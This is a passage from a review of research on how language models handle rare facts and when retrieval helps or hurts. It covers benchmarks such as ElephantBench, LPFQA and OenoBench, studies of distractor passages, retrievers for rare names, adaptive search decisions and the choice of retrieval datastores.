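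Recall also depends on how much of the web the tester collects. In a sample of 100 subjects, 20 documents held only 41% of the information in 200. If the tester collects only 20, a true statement found only in the fiftieth document counts against the model's precision, and omitting it doesn't lower the model's recall.

### Facts with two documented answers

When sources disagree, a tester can pick one answer, drop the question, or ask for both answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) requires both answers in ElephantBench, a closed-book test with 1,094 questions.

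They looked for disagreements in web pages that developers would normally discard. Before training, developers often run a classifier that scores each page for quality and removes the low scorers. Pan and colleagues applied one of these classifiers to a public web corpus and kept the low scorers. They then built the questions in several steps:

1. A language model labeled each page by topic, and a program paired pages that had the same topic or mentioned the same name. This avoided comparing every page with every other.
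2. The model read both pages in each pair and marked whether they agreed, conflicted or were about different facts.
3. For each of 4,127 conflicts, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote two questions, one naming the subject and one describing it.
4. A language model checked both answers against the original pages, and a second one with web search looked for independent support for each.
5. People reviewed what was left.

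Only 13% of the 8,254 candidate questions were kept. One asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth. A page on the film site IMDb gives August 26, 1910, and a poetry site gives August 27, the day she was baptized.

Models are prompted to list every value they recall from reputable sources, or one value if they know only one. A response is complete if it has both answers, partial if it has one, and failed if it has neither or adds a wrong one. The table gives percentages for some of the 32 models.

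| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4 | 45.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4 | 47.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2 | 50.5 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0 | 64.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7 | 17.0 | 81.4 |

The top three models almost always gave at least one of the two documented answers, but gave both only about half the time. Their order means little because the 1,094 questions come from only 402 separate conflicts, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly five points. For 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave both answers.

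Pan and colleagues then tested whether the number of documents behind each answer predicts these results. For each question, they counted the documents in the corpus that support each answer, leaving out the pages used to write the question. They took logarithms, put both counts on a common scale (z₁ for the more common answer and z₂ for the less common one), and fitted

Y = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

where Y is the share of models with a given outcome. Each β estimates how that share changes when one answer's count rises by one standard deviation and the other count stays the same. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

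| More documents for | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more common answer | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The less common answer | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

Models fail less often when more documents support the common answer, but mostly because they then give that answer alone. Their responses are more complete only when more documents support the less common answer. This fits the finding of Kandpal and colleagues that the number of documents about a fact matters more than the fame of its subject.

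These are correlations, and the counts come from a public corpus, not from the models' own training data. If many documents support both answers, the disagreement may be well known, and some pages will describe it. Thirty of the 32 models gave both estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic, 50 million and upwards of 100 million, but they may have learned both from pages that discuss the range rather than by combining pages that each give one figure.

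### How rare these facts are

Pan and colleagues call these long-tail facts, but the quality classifier scores pages, and a badly written page can state a well-known fact. Mother Teresa's date of birth appears on a great many pages, regardless of the score the classifier gives the poetry site. Other questions ask when Frederick Douglass was born and when Marilyn Monroe died.

The fourth step of the construction also makes rare facts less likely to be included. A question was kept only if authoritative sources other than the original pages, such as Wikipedia, supported both answers, so a fact found only on two discarded pages could never pass. ElephantBench strongly favors reliable answers over rare facts.

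The scores also suggest that the facts in ElephantBench are no rarer than those in FACTS Parametric, whose answers are all in Wikipedia. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed about 21% of the questions in FACTS Parametric but failed outright on only 2% in ElephantBench. The comparison is rough, because ElephantBench accepts either of two answers as partial success, and usually only the second is rare.

A model that leaves out the second answer may still have learned it. Without thinking, Qwen3.5 2B gave Douglass's birth year as 1818 and added that some sources have 1817. With thinking, it gave only 1818 and described the records as consistent. Thinking usually helped across models, and it raised GPT-5.6-Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points. But some partial answers surely come from a model treating one account as correct.

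A model is sometimes right to leave out one of ElephantBench's reference answers, because the sources confirm only that somebody reported an answer, not that it is true. One question asks where Barack Obama was born, and its two reference answers are Honolulu and Mombasa. The second comes from a conspiracy theory, so a model that answers only Honolulu loses credit even though it is right. Another question asks for the European release date of the video game *Kingdom Hearts Re:coded*, and no model gave both reference dates. One source gives January 14, 2011 for Europe, while the other gives January 11 for "the west", which may well mean North America.

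ElephantBench offers some newer evidence about subjects that encyclopedias neglect. Averaged over the models, 39% of answers about people, organizations and events were complete, compared with 12% for government and civic affairs and 6% for consumer products. No model gave both reported dollar prices of the Freedom 251, a cheap phone. Pan and colleagues suggest that developers repeat Wikipedia in their training data, which would favor prominent people and events over prices and vote counts. This explanation would be consistent with WildHallucinations, though the kinds of disagreement also differ between fields.

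### Questions from professional forums

*LPFQA* (2025), a test from ByteDance and Peking University, draws on forums where professionals ask each other for help. Experts chose more than 50 forums, and the team collected over 2,000 discussions posted after January 2025. Language models extracted the questions and answers, discarded threads without a clear and undisputed answer, and rewrote the remaining questions, adding wrong options to those that became multiple-choice. Specialists then checked that each answer was right and that the question was obscure enough. The team also tried the questions on several models and removed the very easy ones, which left 430.

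The test relies on the forum and a specialist's approval to establish that an answer is true, and on the specialist's opinion to establish that it is rare. It doesn't use document counts to confirm either. Its advantage over ElephantBench is that a specialist can accept an answer that no encyclopedia contains. However, this takes a lot of expert time, which keeps the test small.

Eleven models scored between 45% and 54%, with GPT-5 at the top. With 430 questions, each score has a margin of error of almost five points, so most of the ranking is uncertain. Computer science had the lowest average, 41%, and electronics the highest, 55%. The question format may explain part of that difference, because most of the electronics questions are multiple-choice, which allows lucky guesses, while 49 of the 58 computer science questions need a written answer.

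In a sample of wrong answers, over 73% came from missing knowledge or misread questions, and another 16% came from faulty reasoning. A search engine might supply the missing facts, but it would help much less when a model has misunderstood the question.

ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) pairs LPFQA with Encyclo-K, which takes single statements from books and combines them into questions. The statements can be recombined, so the test is easy to renew. Books also give each answer a definite source, though they can be wrong or out of date.

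### A wine test and the limits of its audit

Wine has official registers, professional exams and a research literature, so a tester can check many answers against an authority. *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) has 3,266 multiple-choice questions built from 38,104 facts. Some come from such sources, including government and intergovernmental bodies, but Wikipedia and Wikidata supplied about 65% of the facts.

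Khudov allowed language models to reword facts but never to supply them. An audit in April 2026 found that 19 of the 35 original collection programs broke this rule by including facts that a language model had written but that appeared to come from websites. Khudov rebuilt all 19. Readers of the finished questions would probably not have noticed the invented facts, since each would have been listed with a source like all the others.

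Khudov also checked the 97 questions that all 16 tested model configurations got wrong. Of these, 54 were defective, with flaws such as a wrong reference answer or duplicate options, and Khudov dropped nine more as doubtful. Only the remaining 34 were simply hard.

Khudov also examined which questions people and models could answer closed-book, meaning without the source fact. In a sample, a panel of three language models classified about 83% of the questions as answerable this way, while a human reviewer classified about 12% as answerable. Khudov concludes that language models greatly overestimate this share.

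That is true for people but less clear for models. The reviewer's 12% is presumably the share of questions that the reviewer felt able to answer, because guessing among four options would get 25%. In the main evaluation, the models apparently saw only the questions and options, and the best ones got between 81% and 84% right. Adjusted for guessing, a score of 83% means that a model could answer about 77% of the questions. The panel's estimate was therefore close to what leading models could do.

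Khudov measured agreement between the panel and the reviewer with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The result was 0.007. This low value mostly reflects the difference in how often they accepted questions. The panel accepted 83% and the reviewer 12%, so kappa couldn't have been higher than about 0.05 even if the panel had accepted every question that the reviewer did.

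Predicting the models' results on individual questions is a better test of the panel, and its labels do this only roughly. The panel marked 1,601 questions as answerable without the source, and the models averaged 33 points higher on these than on the other 1,665. Some of this gap is circular, because the panel used models from the same families as those evaluated. Claude Opus 4.7 and o3 still got about 70% of those 1,665 questions right, including many that the panel labeled as needing the source.

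## What retrieved text adds, and when it does harm

A model may miss a question because its training corpus lacked the fact, because its weights never stored it, or because it can't recall what it stored. A passage that states the answer could help in all of these cases, but the system has to decide to search, find the passage, and read the answer out of it. Reading is the easiest step to study first, because an experimenter can skip the search and give the model an oracle passage.

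### Reading the right passage

Gu and colleagues did this with NanoKnow's covered questions. They gave the model about 200 words, centered on the answer, from a document that had passed their check. For SQuAD, they also tried the Wikipedia paragraph the question was written from. The table shows how often an LLM judge accepted answers from the stronger of two d32 checkpoints, which has 1.9 billion parameters.

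| What the model sees with the question | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.6% | 16.9% |
| One distractor | 19.4% | 15.4% |
| Passage from the training corpus | 49.2% | 55.1% |
| SQuAD's own paragraph | – | 74.0% |
| Corpus passage next to the question, after four distractors | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Corpus passage first, then four distractors | 37.8% | 36.7% |

The passage more than doubled the score on Natural Questions, although all of these answers were already in the corpus. This is direct evidence that a model can need retrieval even for facts its corpus contains.

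Even with the passage, d32 still missed about half of these questions. Some of those failures may have occurred because the passage was cut too short to include the name that the question asks about. The language model that checked each document received 256 words on either side of the answer, while d32 received only about 100. SQuAD's own paragraphs don't have this problem, and d32 did much better with them.

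Gu and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models benefit more from retrieval holds only when the benefit is measured as a ratio. On Natural Questions, the passage multiplied the average score by 2.4 for the smallest size, d20, and by 1.9 for the largest, d34. But d34 gained about 25 percentage points, while d20 gained about one.

Accuracy also depends less on a fact's frequency when the model is given a passage. It still rose from the rarest facts to the most frequent, but more slowly than in the closed-book test, especially on SQuAD.

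Kandpal and colleagues found the opposite trend in 2023. They gave GPT-Neo models 300 words from the Wikipedia page that supports each answer in Natural Questions, and accuracy fell as the relevant document count rose. The human readers in their study showed the same pattern.

Passage quality may explain the disagreement. Kandpal and colleagues used passages from pages already known to support the answer. NanoKnow selects passages with an automatic checker, and a question in its rarest group may depend on a single passage that the checker wrongly accepted. A question with 60 accepted passages is much less likely to have only wrongly accepted ones.

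### Does earlier exposure help with reading?

NanoKnow has no corpus passages for uncovered questions, but SQuAD has a paragraph for every question. Given those paragraphs, the same d32 checkpoint answered 74.0% of covered questions and 68.0% of uncovered ones. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that what a model learned in training complements the text it is given.

A simple calculation shows that memory could produce a gap of this size. Suppose the model reads the answer correctly 68% of the time in both groups and falls back on memory when it fails. On covered questions, its memory alone is right 16.9% of the time, so it should score

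0.68 + 0.32 × 0.169 ≈ 73.4%

which is very close to the real 74.0%. But this assumes that the questions a model misreads are as easy to remember as the rest. They are probably harder, in which case memory explains less of the gap.

The two groups may also differ in difficulty. One of the d20 checkpoints answered only 0.2% of the covered SQuAD questions closed-book, so it could recall almost none of the answers. With the paragraph, it still scored 8.1% on covered questions and 6.8% on uncovered ones. Another d20 checkpoint scored about the same on both (5.2% and 5.4%), so this evidence is weak.

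The wording of the answers has a clearer effect. By exact match, the gap for d32 was 13.3 points (68.6% versus 55.3%), more than twice the gap under the LLM judge. The judge must have accepted many answers to uncovered questions that were right but worded differently from the reference. This is probably a side effect of NanoKnow's string matching, since a long or unusual reference answer is hard to find word for word in a corpus and hard for a model to reproduce exactly.

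The gap left to explain is about 6 points, and memory could explain most of it or only a little. One could test this by training a second model without the documents that answer the covered questions, as Kandpal and colleagues did for closed-book tests, and then giving both models the same paragraphs. If the second model still showed the gap, it would be due to difficulty.

### When the text doesn't help

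Real searches also return wrong passages, or distractors. In NanoKnow, one distractor on its own lowered d32's score on Natural Questions from 22.6% with no text to 19.4%. Adding distractors to the right passage also lowered the score, by an amount that depended on the order of the passages. With four distractors, the model scored 43.2% when the right passage came just before the question and 37.8% when the distractors came between them. It scored lowest with distractors on both sides of the right passage.

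Even 37.8% is far above the closed-book score, so search still helps this model a lot when only one of the five passages it returns is good.

The harm may be greater in practice. Gu and colleagues took a random 200-word excerpt from each of the highest-ranked documents that lacked the answer string. A real search system that works with short passages picks those that best match the question, which are likely to be more misleading.

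Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, reports much more serious harm. Pandey gave 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA to four models with between 360 million and 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to run on modest hardware. Each model first answered closed-book, and Pandey used these answers to sort the questions into known and unknown for that model. Each model then answered again with retrieved text.

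The largest, Qwen2.5 7B, knew 18.5% of the answers. With text from an ordinary search, it got 8.0% of its unknown questions right but lost 51.2% of its known ones. The overall change was

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3.0 points

When given passages that contained the answer, the model got 14.6% of the unknown questions right but got 41.6% of the known ones wrong, for a net gain of about 4.2 points. Pandey concludes that models of this size mostly can't use what they retrieve.

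That is hard to reconcile with NanoKnow, where a model about a quarter of the size answered half the questions when it had the passage. The most likely explanation is that many of Pandey's passages did not answer the question. They only had to contain the answer string, and they came from a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia. The article that a question was based on therefore had roughly a one-in-fifty chance of being in the sample, yet 756 of the 1,000 questions had a matching passage. Many of those matches must be coincidental. For a question about which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, for example, any passage that mentions Denmark would count as a match. In about a quarter of its failures, the 7B model replied that it couldn't tell from the text, and some of those replies were probably correct.

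Pandey graded by exact match, which also makes the results look worse, and estimates that accepting longer correct answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Some of the loss of known answers is ordinary instability. A question counts as known if the model got it right once, so any change to the prompt can only lower the score on that group, even if the added text does no harm.

Pandey's study is better evidence of how irrelevant text distracts models than of how well they read. In a smaller test with 200 questions, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 19.5% with no text and 12.0% when told to answer from the retrieved text. When told to use the text only if it helped, it scored only 12.5%, so it evidently couldn't ignore irrelevant text.

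Small models can read well when the passage is short and clear. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) built WiTQA, a dataset that pairs each question with a supporting passage from Wikipedia. They chose the passages by having another model score how clearly each one stated the fact being asked about. The passages average 214 characters. Given them, Flan-T5-small, a model with only 60 million parameters, answered 78.1% of the questions correctly.

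Some of the model's errors came from picking the nearest name in the passage. For example, one passage describes Susanna Wesley as the daughter of Samuel Annesley and Mary White, and the mother of John and Charles Wesley. When asked who Charles Wesley's mother was, the model answered "Mary White", whose name appears closer to his than Susanna's does.

### Finding passages about rare subjects

Retrieval would be most useful for rare facts, but search systems can have trouble with rare subjects too. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues used BM25 to fetch three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. The search found the answer somewhat less often when there were few relevant documents. Even so, the GPT-Neo models did better with the paragraphs at every level of frequency, and they gained most on the rarest facts.

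The weakness is greater in dense retrievers, which compare vectors instead of matching words. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "In what city was John XIX born?" John XIX, an eleventh-century pope, was born in Rome, but Contriever, a widely used dense retriever, returned a page about John X of Antioch, who was born in Latakia, Syria. Contriever's training had included few names like these, so its vectors mostly captured "John". BM25 is less likely to make this mistake because it gives "XIX" much more weight than "John".

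Zhang and colleagues trained Contriever further on questions about obscure subjects, in four steps:

1. They turned facts from Wikidata into questions, keeping only subjects with few page views.
2. They used Contriever to turn each question into a vector.
3. A second model tried to reconstruct the original question from the vector alone.
4. They kept the questions that it reconstructed well and used them to train the new retriever.

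The third step is based on the idea that the vectors can represent any name that survives the round trip, so the retriever can learn from it. The table compares the resulting retriever, also called RPDR, with others on PopQA. A search counts as successful if any of its top ten passages contains the answer string. "Rare" subjects have a frequency between 10 and 100, and "frequent" ones above 10,000, apparently measured in monthly page views.

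| Retriever | Answer found, rare | Answer found, frequent | GPT-3.5 correct, rare | GPT-3.5 correct, frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22.7% | 50.3% |
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% | 30.5% | 42.6% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 80.0% | 29.7% | 52.7% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 89.9% | – | – |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 81.3% | 41.4% | 52.1% |

Contriever and NV-Embed, a newer and larger dense retriever, both found far fewer answers for rare subjects than for frequent ones. On this dataset, BM25 found more answers for rare subjects than for frequent ones. A famous name appears in many passages, so matching it narrows the search very little, whereas an obscure name may appear in only a few.

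The last two columns show how the value of a search depends on what the model already knows. With RPDR's passages, GPT-3.5 gained 18.7 points on rare subjects and only 1.8 on frequent ones. BM25 raised its score on rare subjects but lowered it by 7.7 points on frequent ones, where the model often knew the answer already and the search often failed to find it.

Most of RPDR's advantage seems to come from training on this type of question. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version on randomly chosen questions from the same pool, without the reconstruction test, and it found 66.8% of the answers for rare subjects. So 14.5 of the 22.2 points that RPDR gained over Contriever came from the extra training, and selecting questions with the reconstruction test added the other 7.7. The training questions resemble PopQA's, since both start from Wikidata facts and templates, so the gain might be smaller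 on questions that people type themselves.

Zhang and colleagues read 50 of RPDR's failures and found that 72% involved names with complicated spellings, such as Ernő Noskó, a Hungarian footballer. The reconstruction step fails on such names, so the retriever never trains on them. BM25 avoids this problem because it only has to match the letters. A small classifier that sent each question to either RPDR or BM25 raised the share of answers found for rare subjects from 74.5% to 79.1%.

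### Deciding by popularity

If a bad passage can make a model miss a question it would otherwise answer correctly, it makes sense to search only when the model is likely to be wrong. *When Not to Trust Language Models* measured how retrieval changed the answers of one of the strongest GPT-3 models of the time. Mallen and colleagues gave it the PopQA questions twice, once without retrieved text and once with the top paragraph that Contriever found in Wikipedia.

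| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 24% | 10% |
| **Wrong without it** | 17% | 49% |

Adding a retrieved paragraph corrected the model's answer on 17% of the questions and made a correct answer wrong on 10%, so accuracy rose from 34% to 41%. A system that always chose correctly between the answers given with and without the paragraph would have scored 51%. The newly wrong answers mostly came from failed searches. The paragraph contained the right answer for only 14% of them, compared with 88% of the corrected ones.

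To get some of the missing 10 points, Mallen and colleagues had the system search only when the subject's page views fell below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each relation, such as director or place of birth, choosing the value that gave the highest accuracy on practice questions.

The best system scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best system that treated all questions alike. It used text generated by the model for questions about popular subjects and Contriever's paragraphs for the others. It also roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3, since prompts without a paragraph are shorter. The method did little for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because they answered so few questions correctly without retrieval that the best threshold triggered it for nearly every question.

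A threshold based on the subject's popularity treats every fact about a famous person as well known. With WiTQA, Maekawa and colleagues replaced page views with counts of how often the subject appears in facts extracted from Wikipedia articles and how often it appears there with the relation in question. Accuracy rose steadily with both counts but not with page views.

Retrieval hurt large models mainly on well-known facts. When asked where George H.W. Bush went to college, GPT-3.5 correctly answered Yale. BM25 then supplied a passage about his presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University, and the model changed its answer to Texas A&M. Correct passages improved every model tested, so the harm came from bad search results rather than from retrieval itself.

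Search had the most trouble with little-known facts about famous subjects. Fewer than 60% of the top passages contained the answer to these questions, because many passages mention the subject for other reasons. Answering these questions from memory, as a page-view threshold would require, can also be a poor choice. Using both counts to choose between memory and search improved accuracy by up to 10.1%.

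Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Long-tail Knowledge in Retrieval Augmented Large Language Models*, score each question using several signals, including word frequency and the model's confidence. Searching only for questions with a high score made several retrieval systems more than four times as fast on average, with slightly better answers. But the formula compares the model's answer with the reference answer, so as defined it can't be used for a new question that has no reference answer yet.

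### How current models decide to search

Commercial models now come with a search tool and decide when to use it. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; latest experiments from August 2026) studies those decisions with two sets of questions. The first has 783 questions about facts that were fixed before the models' training data ended, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996. The second has 288 questions about facts that changed afterwards, so a model has to search to get them right. The models could search up to twice per question, and the prompt did not encourage them to.

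| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, search allowed | Changed facts, search allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% |

The models don't reliably recall the older facts, though Kale describes these as answerable without retrieval because they predate the end of training. Without retrieval, Haiku missed well over half of these questions, and even GPT-5 gained 15 points from search.

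The models were fairly good at choosing when to search. Haiku searched for 681 of the 783 questions. Without search, it had answered only 36% of those correctly, compared with about 79% of the 102 for which it didn't search. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 40% and 94%. (Kale's question-by-question results for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 don't match their overall scores, so they can't support the same calculation.)

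Search also harmed Haiku's answers less than it had harmed GPT-3's. It corrected 295 of Haiku's wrong answers and turned 33 right ones wrong, a ratio of about nine to one. For GPT-3 on PopQA, the ratio was less than two to one, although the questions were different and GPT-3 could not choose the paragraph it was given. More than a third of Haiku's searches were for questions it had already answered correctly on its own. At about one cent per search, this may be a reasonable price for checking.

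Accuracy on the older facts fell as the number of searches rose. GPT-5 was right 92% of the time with no searches, 85% with one and 71% with two. Kale interprets this as a sign that unnecessary searches can do harm. But the models chose how often to search, and they presumably searched more when a question was hard, which would produce the same pattern even if every search helped.

On the changed facts, the models searched on 88% to 94% of the questions and got all the rest wrong. But the skipped searches explain only a small part of their errors. If GPT-5 had searched on every question and succeeded at the same rate as when it did search, its score would have risen from 71.4% to about 77.5%.

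The larger problem was the search itself. When Kale sent each question to Google and gave GPT-5 a summary of the top two results, it scored 90.9%. The other three models also scored above 85% this way. The comparison is between whole systems, so it can't show which part of the built-in search was at fault, but two annotators also classified a sample of the failures by cause:

- **A bad query.** Asked who led the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, a model searched for "OKF CEO" and gave the name of a later leader.
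- **A bad source.** For the question about Mozambique, the query was fine, but the model relied on a 1975 newspaper article about the country's first president.
- **A misread source.** Asked where the latest Summer Olympics took place, a model found a list that included Paris in 2024 and answered Tokyo.

Misreading sources was the least common cause of failure for every model, accounting for 7% to 17% of failures. So these models, unlike the small ones in NanoKnow, rarely failed because they misread the right passage.

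Search also made the models overconfident. Kale asked for a confidence score with each answer and measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. With search allowed, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Sonnet 4.6. A system that relies on a model's stated confidence to decide whether to search again would therefore stop too early on some questions.

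Stronger models still gain a lot from search on questions about specialized work. *ORQA* (2026) tests professional knowledge with 480 questions. On the closed-book, multiple-choice version, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.4%, GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.7%. A basic web search tool raised the frontier models' scores to between 78% and 80% and narrowed the differences between them. When the models had to write their own answers, their closed-book scores were 7 to 9 points lower, and search raised them to between 71% and 73%.

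## Which corpus to retrieve from

A search can only return what its datastore contains. The models in ORQA searched the open web, but in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note that most retrieval systems up to then searched a few billion tokens at most, often just Wikipedia. They add that researchers had studied what makes good training data much more than what makes a good datastore.

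### Wikipedia against the web

*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large-scale test. Its datastore, MassiveDS, has 1.4 trillion tokens, 83% of them from general web pages. The rest come from scientific papers, code, books, question-and-answer forums, mathematics, biomedical articles and two copies of Wikipedia. The table compares Llama 2 7B's results with no retrieval, with three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and with three from MassiveDS.

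| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia | MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| Natural Questions | 26.6% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 45.8% | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| MedQA (medical licensing exams) | 36.6% | 38.5% | 39.4% |

Adding the other 1.4 trillion tokens did not improve the score on Natural Questions. Its annotators took the answers from a 2018 version of Wikipedia, so the small datastore already suited it. The result is mildly encouraging for large datastores, because the extra text didn't crowd out the right pages. The score on TriviaQA, whose evidence comes partly from the wider web, rose by another 4.4 points. The MedQA scores are too close to rank the datastores, since the official test has 1,273 questions and each score has a margin of error of nearly three points.

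Shao and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes with the size of the datastore. Indexing dozens of datastores would have taken too much computation, so they searched the full collection once for each question, kept a long list of results, and deleted some at random. The top three remaining results were the ones that a search of a smaller random sample would have returned. Accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions kept rising with datastore size. With fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, Llama 2 7B beat the 13-billion-parameter version used without retrieval. The weaker Pythia models stayed near chance on MMLU and MedQA regardless of datastore size.

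MassiveDS is hard to use because a full search needs 12.4 terabytes of memory. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a smaller alternative, CompactDS, by discarding most of the web text. They kept C4 and, from another cleaned web collection called DCLM-Baseline, the pages that a classifier rated as highly educational. This cut the web portion from 894 billion words to 172 billion. Wikipedia, books, textbook-like PDFs, mathematics, papers, code and forums bring the total to 380.5 billion words. They also compressed the vectors so that the index fits in 456 gigabytes. The system searches the compressed vectors for candidates, then ranks them using a stronger model's uncompressed vectors, which are stored on disk.

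Lyu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of exam-style questions. For every datastore in the table, they used only the compressed search and gave the model three passages, so the rows are comparable.

| Datastore | Average of five benchmarks | MMLU Pro | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 39.8% | 46.9% |
| Wikipedia (2023 copy) | 49.4% | 43.0% | 48.4% |
| Filtered web pages | 50.0% | 45.1% | 45.9% |
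| Educational text | 51.3% | 47.4% | 45.9% |
| Mathematics | 51.6% | 44.1% | 52.7% |
| CompactDS | 52.2% | 47.7% | 50.3% |

CompactDS beat Wikipedia by 2.8 points on average but the mathematics collection by only 0.6. Most of its advantage on any one benchmark seems to come from a source that suits that benchmark. CompactDS reached 55.1% with ten passages and the second ordering step. Lyu and colleagues base their main reported gains on results like this one, but the Wikipedia datastores didn't get the same improvements, so 2.8 points is a fairer estimate of what the broader collection adds.

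Retrieval did not always raise scores. Retrieving from Wikipedia lowered the score on AGI Eval, a set of questions from admissions tests, from 56.2% to 54.6%. On GPQA's science questions, CompactDS left the 8B model's biology score unchanged and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's scores in all three subjects by 2 to 5 points. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, gained 5 points on a subset of GPQA, but that subset has only 198 questions, so the gain is about ten questions.

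CompactDS also scored higher than Google Search, 55.1% to 51.3%, although the comparison favored CompactDS in two ways. Lyu and colleagues removed any paragraph from Google's results that shared 13 consecutive words with the question, but removed paragraphs from CompactDS only if they closely resembled a question. The model also received about 1,500 words from Google and 2,560 from CompactDS. Without the strict filter, Google's score on MMLU rose from 70.5% to 73.1%, compared with 75.3% for CompactDS. With QwQ 32B, the two scored about the same.

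### Searching text the model has already read

These datastores contain the kind of text that developers train models on, so the model has probably already seen some of the passages it retrieves. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, tested how much retrieving such passages helps. They trained five models with between 6.4 and 77.8 billion parameters on web pages, papers, Wikipedia and mathematics, then let each model search the same collections, which total about 1.2 trillion tokens.

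To express the benefit as training compute, they fitted a curve to the scores the models got on MMLU without retrieval:

y = 0.25 + 0.69 / [1 + exp(−0.80 · (log₁₀ x − 22.4))]

Here y is accuracy and x is the number of calculations used in training. The curve starts at 25%, the score for guessing among four options, and levels off at 94%, because some MMLU questions are faulty. For each model, Fang and colleagues found the x at which the curve reaches the model's score *with* retrieval, and divided it by the compute they had actually used. The result is the multiplier in the table's fourth column.

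| Parameters | MMLU, no retrieval | MMLU, with retrieval | Published multiplier | Multiplier with both scores read off the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 | 4.0 |

On average, retrieval raised scores as much as multiplying training compute by 4.9, and at the largest scale by 2.9. That drop is less certain than it looks, because the largest model scored 1.4 points below the curve, which lowers its multiplier. The last column avoids this problem by using the curve for the score without retrieval too, and there the multiplier levels off at about 4. Both figures for the largest model also depend on extending the curve to nearly three times the compute of any model in the study. The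 gain in percentage points, which is simpler to interpret, shrank steadily from 11.9 to 5.5.

The smaller models had trained on only part of the 1.2 trillion tokens, so their searches returned some text they had not trained on. Fang and colleagues tested whether this mattered by restricting the smallest model's search to the exact text it had trained on. It scored 58.6%, compared with 59.0% when it searched a random sample of the same size, in which most of the web pages were new to it. Retrieval therefore provided nearly all of its benefit without adding new information, which fits the evidence that models often fail to recall what they have stored.

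Leaked test questions don't explain the gain. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of the MMLU questions in their collections, but the scores hardly changed when they removed every document that shared 16 consecutive tokens with the test.

The best training data isn't always the best datastore. In one study, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.4% on MMLU after training on DCLM and 42.9% after training on FineWeb-Edu. In a later study by a different team, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.4% when it retrieved from DCLM and 76.6% when it retrieved from FineWeb-Edu, which is about a quarter of DCLM's size.

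### How much of SimpleQA is in Wikipedia

The study's most dramatic result is on SimpleQA, where Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of questions correctly from memory and 74.0% after searching the 1.2 trillion tokens. But Meta has not published that model's training data, so this result can't show what a model gains from searching its own training text. The 1.5% is also unusually low. A version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.3% closed-book in the Active Reading experiments, so differences in prompting or in how often the model declined to answer probably affected the score.

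Over 70% of SimpleQA's answers are in Wikipedia. The model scored 69.0% when retrieving from Wikipedia alone, a datastore of about 22 billion tokens. Adding all the other collections raised this to 73.7%.

How the text was extracted from Wikipedia's pages made a bigger difference. A widely used copy from June 2025 gave 59.1%, nearly ten points less than Fang and colleagues' own copy from the same month. They found that existing copies often leave out tables, bullet points and the boxes of facts beside an article, where many short facts appear.

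The other big improvement came from adding the non-Wikipedia pages that SimpleQA's question writers had cited, which raised the score from 69.0% to 85.2%. Only a small fraction of those pages were in Common Crawl, the archive behind most web-scale datastores, so even a trillion tokens of web text can still lack the pages needed for facts outside Wikipedia. Yandex's developers had found the same problem in their training corpus.

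### Separating access from novelty

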